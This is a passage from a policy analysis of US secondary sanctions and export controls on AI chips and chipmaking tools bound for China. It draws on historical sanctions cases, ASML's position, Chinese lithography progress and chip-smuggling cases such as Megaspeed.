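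It is also unclear how much the sanctions delayed the pipeline. In June officials had predicted a delay of one to three years. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of intelligence that suggested some delay, but noted that large Soviet projects usually ran late anyway and that existing pipelines could carry more gas to Europe. Officials had also given at least five reasons for the sanctions, from punishing Moscow over Poland to limiting Europe's dependence on Soviet gas, so the Europeans could not easily tell what would satisfy Washington.

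Some of the damage to American companies lasted. Caterpillar lost a contract for 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million and could not win back its Soviet business after the sanctions ended. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, and that most of the lost share went to Komatsu of Japan. Delays in getting export licences explain part of that fall, so the events of 1982 were not the only cause. General Electric recovered its European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees began looking for other suppliers or developing their own equipment. A European toolmaker that redesigned its machines to avoid American parts would be doing the same thing.

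The companies in 1982 had signed contracts and had workers who needed the business, and their own governments had directly instructed some of them to ship. Taiwan's government gave TSMC no such instruction when the company obeyed a similar order over Huawei in 2020.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The next major dispute concerned sales that were illegal in the sellers' own countries. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for cutting ship propellers, and Kongsberg Trading of Norway supplied the control equipment. CoCom's rules banned sales of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. Both companies got export approval by understating the goods' capabilities, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*. More precisely cut propellers make less noise, and in one account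 the U.S. Defense Department began to suspect the sale when Soviet submarines became quieter.

After the case became public in 1987, Japan and Norway acted quickly. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine's offices, and the government banned the company from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year. The two most senior executives of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, resigned. In September, Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export-control violations from three years to five. Kongsberg Trading closed down. Norwegian prosecutors could charge only one person because the two-year time limit for export-control offences had run out. In response, the government proposed a new law with a ten-year limit.

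This chronology comes from papers the State Department prepared to argue against mandatory sanctions, circulated as the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The administration argued that Congress would be punishing two countries that were now cooperating, which would make allies less willing to help and might provoke retaliation. Toshiba also hired lobbyists. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, the issue seemed to be calming down until August 1987, when the agency told officials about new evidence linking Toshiba Corporation itself to transfers of microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe. The CIA called the evidence strong but not conclusive.

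Congress imposed sanctions anyway, in a trade act of August 1988, and they took effect that December. The implementing order, which CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* reproduces, barred federal agencies from buying from either subsidiary or its parent. The import ban was narrower, lasting three years and covering only products of Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, so Toshiba Corporation could keep selling its own products to American consumers. Congress also made exceptions to limit the harm to American companies, as the U.S. Customs Service explained in a ruling on a company that wanted to import spare parts for Toshiba machines.

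The sanctions cannot have caused the reforms in Japan and Norway, because most of the reforms came more than a year before the sanctions. The prospect of sanctions might have caused them, though the State Department credited its own diplomacy. The Japanese government was also watching a hostile Congress debate penalties on one of Japan's best-known companies, which probably made some difference.

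#### The general law of 1988

The same trade act created a permanent sanctions law for future cases, now section 4611 of the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense*. The president must ban a foreign company's products from import and from federal purchases for two to five years if the company violated a regulation that a country issued under the CoCom agreement and the violation substantially improved Soviet-bloc capabilities in submarines, missiles or other critical technologies. If the violation did not have that effect, the president may impose the same bans.

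The law therefore applies only to sellers who broke a national rule implementing CoCom's controls. It does not cover companies in countries that had no such rules, or companies whose governments lawfully approved the sale. The U.S. Code's *Export Administration* (2020) still includes the law, although Congress repealed most of the surrounding act in 2018. But CoCom closed in March 1994, so the law has no practical use against anyone selling chips or chipmaking tools to China today.

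Parts of the law would still be worth copying. Its bans extend to a violator's parent company and affiliates, but the president must exempt an affiliate that did not knowingly take part if its home country had an effective export-control system at the time. The law defines such a system as having, among other things, adequate penalties, technical experts to review licences, and investigators with real powers. This gives large companies a reason to want stronger controls at home. A less promising provision lets the attorney general sue the violator for the cost of restoring American military preparedness, which would be very hard to calculate for a few thousand AI chips.

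The next section of the code, on missile technology, applies to foreign companies that knowingly transfer missile equipment that would have been under U.S. jurisdiction "if it were United States-origin equipment". Under this test, the equipment need not contain anything American, and the seller need not have broken its own country's law. The penalties include a two-year denial of certain export licences. A chip law could use the same test to cover a foreign tool whenever an American company would need a licence to sell the equivalent.

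### The 2023 order on Russia's banks

By late 2023 the United States had sanctioned thousands of Russian companies and people, but suppliers in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were still selling Russia useful goods. There were too many to pursue one by one, so on 22 December President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened the banks that handled their payments. A foreign bank could lose its accounts at American banks, or have its property frozen, for significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) points out that this applied even if the bank did not know the transactions involved that industry.

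Banks in China, the UAE and Turkey that worked with Russia reacted within weeks. They increased their checks, asked for more documents and trained more staff, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. ThePrint reports that American officials also travelled to Turkey and the UAE to warn that companies could lose access to Western markets.

Some banks went further than the order required. Cyprus Mail's *Turkish-Russian trade hit by fresh US sanctions threat* (2024), citing seven people familiar with the matter, reports delays in Turkish payments for Russian crude oil. The order did not explicitly target energy, and the US government wanted Russian oil to keep flowing because a shortage would have raised petrol prices in an election year. Refusing lawful business to reduce the risk of a penalty is called over-compliance, and it is rational for a bank. A bank earns only a small fee on each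 payment but could be ruined by losing its dollar accounts, and ignorance was no defence under this order.

Chinese goods exports to Russia also fell 29%, from $10.7 billion in December 2023 to $7.6 billion in March 2024, according to Trade Data Monitor figures in the Financial Times article *Turkey's trade with Russia drops after US pressure*. Part of the drop was probably seasonal, because the Lunar New Year was in February. Electronics and electrical machinery contributed most to the drop. That fits the order's purpose but doesn't prove that the order was responsible, because China sells a lot of electronics anyway. The evidence for the UAE describes what banks did but doesn't show how far trade fell.

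Traders then found other ways to pay. Turkish banks had experience routing transactions through middlemen, and Russia rebuilt its payment channels with them fairly quickly. According to Alexandra Prokopenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, Chinese banks had withstood the initial pressure better because they were larger and less exposed to American penalties. In April 2024 the Bank of Georgia told customers that it would make transfers to Russia in the technology, construction, industrial and aviation sectors only in roubles. The rouble's share of payments for Russian exports was 40% in February 2024, up from less than 15% before the 2022 invasion, according to Russian central bank figures reported by Today in the Markets. The shift had started well before the order, but the largest jump came after it.

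Some pressure remained a year later. Ribakova (2025), an economist, told a congressional commission that the threat of secondary sanctions had significantly hindered financial links and even ordinary trade transactions between China and Russia. She also told the commission that trade between the two countries was booming. Both can be true if the threat made trade slower and more expensive without stopping most of it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) likewise found that China was still trading heavily with Russia, Iran and North Korea through transport and payment networks built for the purpose.

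### What the trade statistics add

Comparing figures from before and after an order can't separate its effect from everything else that happened in those months. Researchers try to isolate the effect statistically by comparing countries, products and dates. The evidence on Russia is mostly about direct sanctions and export controls, so it is useful as a baseline for judging secondary sanctions.

Jiao's draft study of financial sanctions and Russian trade estimates that the first round of excluding Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, reduced EU exports to Russia by 24% and American exports by 53%, on top of the effect of export controls. Chinese exports fell by less than 5%. Cutting off Russian banks therefore had little effect on exports from China, which had not joined the sanctions. The much larger fall in early 2024 suggests that threatening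 the foreign banks reduced trade that the direct measures had barely affected. This comparison is rough, because the 5% is an estimate of one measure's effect and the 29% is simply the change between two months.

The trade data also help distinguish two ways a third country can profit from other countries' restrictions: selling its own version of a restricted product (backfilling), or buying the product from a country that restricts it and reselling it. If resale is common, countries that import more of a product from the EU should also export more of it to Russia. United Nations trade data for 2019 to 2024, broken down into thousands of product categories, show that EU exports of embargoed goods to Russia fell sharply after the controls began, while China, India and Turkey sold Russia more goods of the same kinds. The data contain only limited evidence of the resale pattern, which suggests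 that much of the new trade was backfilling. However, the data may understate resale because they would not correctly record goods that smugglers misdeclare on customs forms.

Chip sales and tool sales to China fall on different sides of this distinction. A Japanese toolmaker that takes an order away from Applied Materials is backfilling with its own product, while the Malaysian reseller passes on chips that Nvidia designed. Tracking American goods would therefore not stop the toolmaker, and persuading Japan to match American controls would do little to stop the reseller.

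### Few toolmakers, many resellers and a much larger target

The toolmakers most resemble the turbine companies that the United States sanctioned in 1982 over the Soviet gas pipeline. There are few of them, they depend on American parts, and nobody could replace them quickly. But the pipeline sanctions collapsed because the sellers' governments backed the companies and the US government decided the dispute was more harmful than the sales, not because the Soviets found other suppliers.

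The precedent the MATCH Act would follow depends on how allies respond to its deadline. If the Netherlands adopted the controls and ASML then broke them, the case would resemble Toshiba's, because the Dutch government would have its own reasons to investigate and American penalties would add to Dutch ones. It would be much more like the 1982 dispute if the Netherlands refused and the Commerce Department extended American law to ASML's machines.

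The penalties of 1988 would not work well against ASML either. Toshiba's American customers could buy machine tools from someone else. Under the exceptions in the general law, Intel could still import spare parts and get service for its ASML machines, and receive anything it had ordered before the sanctions. It could not order new machines, so a ban of two to five years would delay its next factories. The exceptions would make the ban bearable for Intel for a while, but they would also let ASML keep a good part of its American income.

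Chip resellers are more like the companies that supplied Russia, since they are numerous and easy to replace. Threatening their banks makes more sense than pursuing each reseller, and the Russian case suggests that it would slow payments within weeks. Payments for AI servers are also harder to hide among small transactions than payments for the cheap components in many Russian weapons, because a few hundred H200s cost millions of dollars. However, Malaysian banks might over-comply and refuse ordinary electronics business with China, which matters far more to Malaysia than AI chips do. The Bank of Georgia's restriction, for example, covered whole sectors. An order on chips could reduce this risk by naming the Chinese buyers and protecting banks that had made proper checks.

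China's size makes such sanctions harder to use. The 2023 order in effect forced foreign banks to choose between Russia and the dollar, and most had much less to lose by giup Russia. Few banks in Asia could give up China so easily, so an order would have to cover particular customers rather than the whole country. Washington would also have to decide how to treat the Chinese banks that handle the other side of each payment. If it sanctioned a major one, many American companies could not pay their Chinese suppliers, and supply chains for electronics and medicines could stall, according to Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*. This risk was already a reason for restraint in the Russian case, when China was only helping the target and was not the target itself.

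## How much leverage the threat has and how long it lasts

The 2023 threat to foreign banks worked better than the Battle Act's threat to allied governments, largely because the banks could believe it. A company selling chips or tools to China would make the same kind of judgement, which economists write as a simple condition:

$$p \times C > G$$

A seller stops when $pC > G$, where $G$ is its profit on the sales that the U.S. government wants to stop, $C$ is its loss if punished, and $p$ is its estimate of the chance of being punished. That chance depends on whether the government finds out about the sale and whether it then acts. The Malaysian reseller is counting on the government not finding out. ASML publishes China's share of its sales, so it only has to estimate whether the government would carry out the threat.

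### A fine the reseller could never pay

As an illustration, suppose a reseller expects to make $20 million by smuggling H200s and puts the risk of punishment at 10%. The penalty has to cost it more than

$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.10} = \$200\text{ million}$$

Now suppose the company was worth $30 million before the deal. If a court took everything, including the profit, the company would lose $50 million, so a 10% chance of punishment means an expected loss of only $5 million. Raising the maximum fine to $2 billion would change nothing, because the company couldn't pay even $200 million. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". The chance of punishment would have to exceed 40% for the expected loss to outweigh the $20 million profit, and it would have to be higher still if the owners paid themselves that profit straight away. Prison and personal sanctions on the owners are not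 limited by what the company is worth, but the government has to be able to reach the owners.

Cutting off the reseller's supply limits how many deals it can make, but does little to deter the first one, since a trader who expects to lose his supplier afterwards still keeps the $20 million. If the reseller makes one deal a year and runs a 10% risk of getting caught each time, it will make ten on average by the time the government catches it. Doubling the risk halves that to five, provided the owners can't start again under another name.

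The threat has more force further up the supply chain. The manufacturer that sold the reseller its servers might have made a $2 million profit on the order. At the same 10% risk, a penalty of just over $20 million outweighs that profit, and a large manufacturer can pay it. Losing its supply of Nvidia chips would also hurt it badly. BIS can already penalise a manufacturer that has reason to know where the servers are going, so the manufacturer has a good reason to drop a doubtful reseller before BIS has heard of it.

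### A toolmaker that American factories need

A large toolmaker, by contrast, may doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. A hypothetical toolmaker earns $4 billion a year from sales to China that Washington wants to stop. Losing all its American parts and customers would cost it $200 billion, so a 2% chance of that happening should be enough to deter it. But its managers know that American chip factories run on its machines, and they put the chance at 1%. They keep selling because the expected cost is then $2 billion, less than the $4 billion they earn from the sales.

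The table compares this with two smaller threats. All the numbers are illustrations.

| Threat | Cost to the toolmaker | Chance its managers give it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all U.S. parts and customers | $200 billion | 1% | $2 billion |
| Loss of some U.S. parts for a limited time | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| A single fine | $1 billion | 90% | $0.9 billion |

Only the middle threat exceeds the $4 billion profit. The fine is believable but so small that the toolmaker could treat it as a cost of doing business. The best penalty for this purpose would cost the toolmaker a lot and American chipmakers little, because Washington would then have less reason to back down.

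ASML's real position is close to the one in the example. ASML (2026) announced in July that Intel was using High NA machines, the newest kind of EUV machine, to make products already on sale. No other company could supply or repair them. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, questions whether the United States would seize allied companies' assets and cut them off from its technology. It expects the administration to enforce the MATCH Act no further than it has to. If ASML's managers think so too, the act's harshest penalties will have little effect on them.

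The United States could instead block the sale itself, which would not depend on ASML believing a threat. If Commerce forbade the use of ASML's San Diego light sources in machines bound for China, ASML would have no light source for those machines but could still equip the ones for Intel. But ChinaTalk names a second supplier of such lasers, Gigaphoton of Japan, so the restriction would also need Japanese help or American jurisdiction over Gigaphoton's lasers.

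Because of the AI boom, customers want more machines than ASML can build, even with the 30% rise in capacity that it planned for 2027, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Any American penalty that interrupted production would therefore hurt chipmakers everywhere, which makes the threat less credible. But the shortage also means that ASML would lose less by giving up China, because it could sell some of the machines to other customers. TSMC had the same advantage when it dropped Huawei in 2020. How much this helps ASML depends on the type of machine. Much of the extra demand is for EUV machines, which China can't buy anyway, although ASML is also considering 30% more capacity for immersion machines in each of the next two years.

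### What the Chinese market is worth

ASML said in July that it expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Its latest forecast for total sales that year is €44 to €45 billion, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), so China should bring in about €9 billion. At ASML's forecast company-wide gross margin of around 56%, this would leave about €5 billion before research and overheads. China's share was 16% in the first half of the year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). If the 20% forecast holds, the share will be about 23% in the second half.

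China's share of ASML's sales has roughly halved mainly because ASML's other customers are buying so much more, not because its Chinese business has collapsed. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that China accounted for 42% of machine sales, which exclude servicing, in the third quarter of 2025. That was about €2.3 billion. The forecast for 2026 works out at about €2.2 billion a quarter, including servicing.

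Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML depend on which revenue they include. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026), a note from the consultancy Capstone, puts the loss at up to $8 billion of revenue from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives up to $9 billion, and says that people usually cite only the $1 to $1.5 billion that ASML earns from servicing. The two larger figures are probably ceilings, because they are close to ASML's total sales in China and the act might still allow some sales of its simpler DUV machines, which print without water.

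Servicing in China therefore accounts for only 2% or 3% of ASML's total revenue. A fairly modest penalty could outweigh that income by itself. But a Chinese chipmaker would hesitate to buy a new machine from a company that might not be allowed to repair it, so ASML would lose some sales along with the service contracts. ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income. That can't be true of ASML, though other toolmakers may depend more on China. Tokyo Electron got about two-fifths of its revenue from the country in the year to March 2025, counting machines as well as servicing. It also has competitors, some of them American, for most of its products, so a threat from Washington would be more believable against Tokyo Electron than against ASML.

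### Designing out the American parts

The value of the American parts in a machine is a poor measure of how much the toolmaker depends on them. A light source may be a small share of the price, but the machine can't print anything without one. Suri writes that removing American technology from ASML's supply chain would be "extremely challenging". ASML owns the San Diego light-source business and could in principle move production to Europe, but the technology would still be American. ASML would also have to replace practically every chip in the machine because of the December 2024 test for chips.

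How much redesign is worthwhile depends on where Washington sets the threshold for American content. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, the maker of a tool with 30% controlled American content would only have to replace enough parts to reach 25%, though the tool would still have to pass the foreign direct product tests. Under the MATCH Act's zero threshold, the toolmaker would have to replace all of that content. A partial redesign would then be pointless, and a toolmaker that did redesign would have a reason to drop all its American suppliers.

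After 1999, one American part on the State Department's munitions list, however small its share of the satellite, was enough to put a European satellite under American export control and, in practice, keep it off a Chinese rocket. After learning that two American companies, Hughes and Loral, had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress had moved commercial satellites and their parts to that list from the Commerce Department's export list. Alcatel's satellite business, later Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering a satellite with no listed American parts, which the industry called "ITAR-free" after the initials of the munitions rules. Chinese rockets launched several of them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007.

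The American share of the satellite market fell in these years, and American manufacturers blamed the rules. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s and stronger European competitors probably explain some of the loss. In 2013 Congress let the president move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list, though not for export to China.

The redesign did not last. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics company, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported parts without the licences that the munitions rules required. Thales Alenia had been using Aeroflex parts in the belief that they were not on the munitions list, and it stopped offering the ITAR-free satellite. It had a strong commercial reason to avoid American parts, but it managed this for only a few satellites and then found that it had been wrong about some components. ASML would have a much harder job, because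 it plans to ship about 130 immersion machines this year, each with far more suppliers to check, and under the current rules it must also ask which machines made the chips in them.

A toolmaker would also have to finish the redesign while China still wanted its machines. If the redesign took until the mid-2030s, Chinese toolmakers might have taken much of the market by then. The faster they improve, the less reason ASML has to spend billions on a machine without American parts.

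American suppliers can lose business even when nobody completes a redesign. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and three other economists studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with American or allied ones. Such losses leave a supplier with less money for the research that makes its parts hard to replace. However, the study concerns sales to China and does not show that European or Japanese toolmakers have begun to avoid American parts.

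### How soon China could do without ASML

Chinese substitutes also weaken the policy. If SMIC could buy a good immersion machine in Shanghai, ASML would have less Chinese profit to protect and would be easier to deter, but deterring it would no longer achieve much.

China is furthest behind in lithography. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and hard to make in sufficient numbers. But in December 2024, Rhodium Group placed even the leading Chinese makers of these tools, Naura and AMEC, well behind the cutting edge. Progress since then may explain some of the difference.

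In July 2026, news reports said that a state-backed company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion machines. It delivered the first five that month or shortly before, and chip factories began testing them for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The planned customers were SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, had predicted that China would produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. It put ASML's current share of the market at 98.7%.

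The deliveries do not refute that forecast, because five machines are not commercial production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards "limited commercial deployment". According to IO+, more than 300 ASML DUV machines, including immersion models, may now be running in Chinese factories. Chinese companies would have to deliver 60 machines a year to replace 300 in five years.

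The machines would also have to be good enough. An immersion machine can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure, but 7-nanometre chips, such as Huawei's AI processors, need several exposures that line up almost perfectly, so a machine that works well at 28 nanometres can still be useless at 7. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. He also reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist, the light-sensitive coating that the machine prints on. Even a perfect Chinese machine would therefore need foreign resist for now, mostly from Japan.

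Forecast dates twelve years away deserve some scepticism, because AI has sped up a good deal of technical research in the past year and a forecast from the summer of 2026 may not have allowed for that. But a factory has to run a lithography machine for months to find out whether it is reliable, and better software does not remove that wait. The late 2020s seem early for Chinese machines to replace ASML's in advanced production. The early 2030s are possible, though the published forecasts give later dates.

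### Whether a cut-off would bring that date forward

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that he also said the Act could lead China to copy Western technology illegally sooner. ASML has a commercial interest in saying this, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

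Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying on the same results day that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked drive. The two executives can both be right. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to give up factory time to a worse Chinese machine, and without that time the Chinese toolmaker can't find and fix the machine's faults. A cut-off would leave SMIC with only Chinese machines to buy, so it would have to put up with their faults and help fix them.

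Cutting off spare parts and service engineers would also give factories more reason to dismantle broken ASML machines and copy what they can. A factory with a service contract wants to keep its machine running, but one that cannot get a broken machine repaired has little to lose by taking it apart. It would not get very far in copying the lenses, because measuring a finished lens does not show how Zeiss polished it.

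Rhodium Group found that earlier controls had accelerated China's efforts to build its own supply chain. The combined sales of China's five largest listed toolmakers grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before Rhodium's December 2024 note. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, an article in a New York University law journal, Steinfeld accepts that the controls have hurt China's chip industry but calls them in many ways counterproductive, partly because they give Chinese companies a stronger motive to invest in their own technology.

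The controls can't account for all of the 30% growth. China was building chip factories rapidly in those years, and foreign toolmakers had record sales there too. Chinese factories were also stockpiling. The average price of the lithography machines they imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while that of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by about 20%. Most of the difference came from factories choosing more advanced machines while they still could. They would have had less reason to do this if Chinese toolmakers had been close to replacing ASML.

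Beijing's policy of building a complete chip industry dates from 2014, before the MATCH Act, and Shanghai Aishengna's machines reached factories while ASML could still sell some immersion models to China. The extra pressure to develop Chinese machines after a cut-off would come mainly from chipmakers, which can now choose between foreign and domestic models.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replied to ASML in an interview reported by IO+. "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry", he said, and it would eventually push ASML out of the market. On this view, continued sales only delay the loss and help China in the meantime. Chinese engineers learn to make 7-nanometre patterns with an immersion machine by working on ASML's, and that skill will carry over to a Chinese machine.

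Servicing also trains local engineers. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, often through subcontractors. If the companies left, these engineers would stay, and Chinese factories could hire them at higher pay. ChinaTalk therefore argues that a servicing ban would not bring the factories to a halt. But the same evidence also supports Moolenaar's argument, because the engineers learned the work from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and every further year of servicing trains more of them.

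It is doubtful that a servicing ban would stop all the affected tools from working within a year, though some experts cited by ChinaTalk think it could. Steinfeld notes that within days of the October 2022 rules, American toolmakers stopped installing equipment and took their workers out of Chinese factories. SMIC was still making AI chips for Huawei two years later. The comparison is imperfect because SMIC could get etching and deposition tools from Japanese and Chinese companies, and some American toolmakers may have kept selling through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. SMIC has no such alternative for lithography. Spare parts, especially lasers, which wear out, would probably run short before skilled people did. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to replace the lasers, and unauthorised suppliers already copy other parts.

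ASML's claim may well be right and still not be a good argument against a cut-off. Suppose China would match ASML's immersion machines in 2036 if sales continued, and in 2033 if they stopped in 2027. The cut-off would leave Chinese factories with ageing machines and poor replacements for six years. From 2033 to 2036 they would have good Chinese machines instead of good Dutch ones, so they could make no better chips than if sales had continued. ASML would lose nine years of Chinese sales, and Washington would lose the ability to threaten to withhold machines three years earlier.

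This reasoning fails if the early start carries over into other technology. A Chinese company that mastered immersion lithography three years sooner might also reach EUV sooner, and it could sell its machines to a factory in a third country that the United States cannot control. The reasoning also fails if some foreign parts still get through the cut-off, because Chinese factories would then have a motive to build their own machines and enough parts to keep the old ones running in the meantime.

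Dassen also objected that the United States is trying to stop China from using eleven-year-old technology while considerable quantities of 3- and 4-nanometre chips already enter the country. Nvidia's H200 is one such chip. If Chinese companies can buy chips from better factories abroad, keeping their own factories behind does less to limit their AI. Supporters of the act could answer that Washington can stop chip sales quickly, whereas a chipmaking machine delivered to China will keep making chips for years, but this answer holds only if Washington is willing to stop the sales.

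Washington could also ask ASML to stop selling upgrades in China but continue ordinary repairs. ASML says that many of its upgrades are software, which can raise a machine's output with little downtime, so a machine lawfully delivered to China years ago can make more chips today than when it arrived. Chinese factories would have less reason to dismantle their machines than if all servicing stopped, and ASML would lose only part of a servicing business that is already a small share of its revenue. The threat behind the request would therefore not need to be very large. However, repairs would still train Chinese engineers, and the factories could keep making AI chips at their present rate.

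## Finding and proving the sales

A penalty can deter a reseller only if the U.S. government has a fair chance of finding the sale and proving it. Chips are much harder to track than chipmaking tools. A server with eight H200s fits on a pallet and may pass through several companies in three countries before anyone uses it. An immersion lithography machine fills a room and doesn't work until ASML's engineers have installed it, so ASML knows where each one went. The U.S. government loses track of tools after installation, when a Chinese factory repairs a machine, buys parts for it or moves it to another plant.

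### How many chips reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probability model scales up from known cases and allows for the chance that each report is false. One reported order was for 2,400 Nvidia H100s, worth $120 million. The H100 preceded the H200 and calculates at the same speed but has less memory.

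Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips. Elsewhere they write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000.

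A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, roughly the bottom of the range. That count may be too high for a minimum, because some cases are allegations that no court has tested, and a chip missing from a data centre in Malaysia is not necessarily in China.

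Epoch's median would be roughly a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger national total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), which includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch's median would be closer to a quarter of that total.

Prices are also evidence of how well enforcement works. According to Grunewald and Fist, press reports from 2024 suggest that smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers little more than legal chips cost in the United States, and arrived within weeks. If smugglers had expected to be caught often, they would have charged much more for the risk.

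### Megaspeed, from suspicion to indictment

The most publicized case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company with affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. A joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in the investigation. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from re-entering the country.

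Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia's 2025 ban, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The imports don't prove that any chips went on to China. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and its ban probably did not stop all of them from supplying Megaspeed.

BIS could have closed that route quickly by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, because every supplier of chips under U.S. control would then have needed a licence to sell to it. It did this only in November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection, when it listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing rests on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that diversion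 took place. BIS could therefore have acted on the same basis much earlier. It could also have sent suppliers "is-informed" letters, as it did with TSMC in 2024. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), and Senator Tim Scott has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a public listing, because it would alert the suspect, who could then move goods and destroy records. That reason was weaker after June 2025, because agents had already questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in person.

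On 8 December 2026 U.S. prosecutors linked Megaspeed to a smuggling case, apparently for the first time. In March they had charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager, over servers sent to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Servers worth more than $510 million allegedly reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The December indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military.

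Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, had testified the week before. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 1 December House members questioned him in private for eleven hours, and he said he did not deny reports of smuggling, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement to the House, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed itself had not diverted any.

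| Point | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers take servers with Nvidia chips into China | Jensen Huang admitted this to the Senate |
| Shao, Liaw and Chang conspired to send servers to China, partly for Megaspeed | Charged; Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | BIS's reason for the Entity Listing |
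| Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence | Some U.S. officials suspect this; China denies it |
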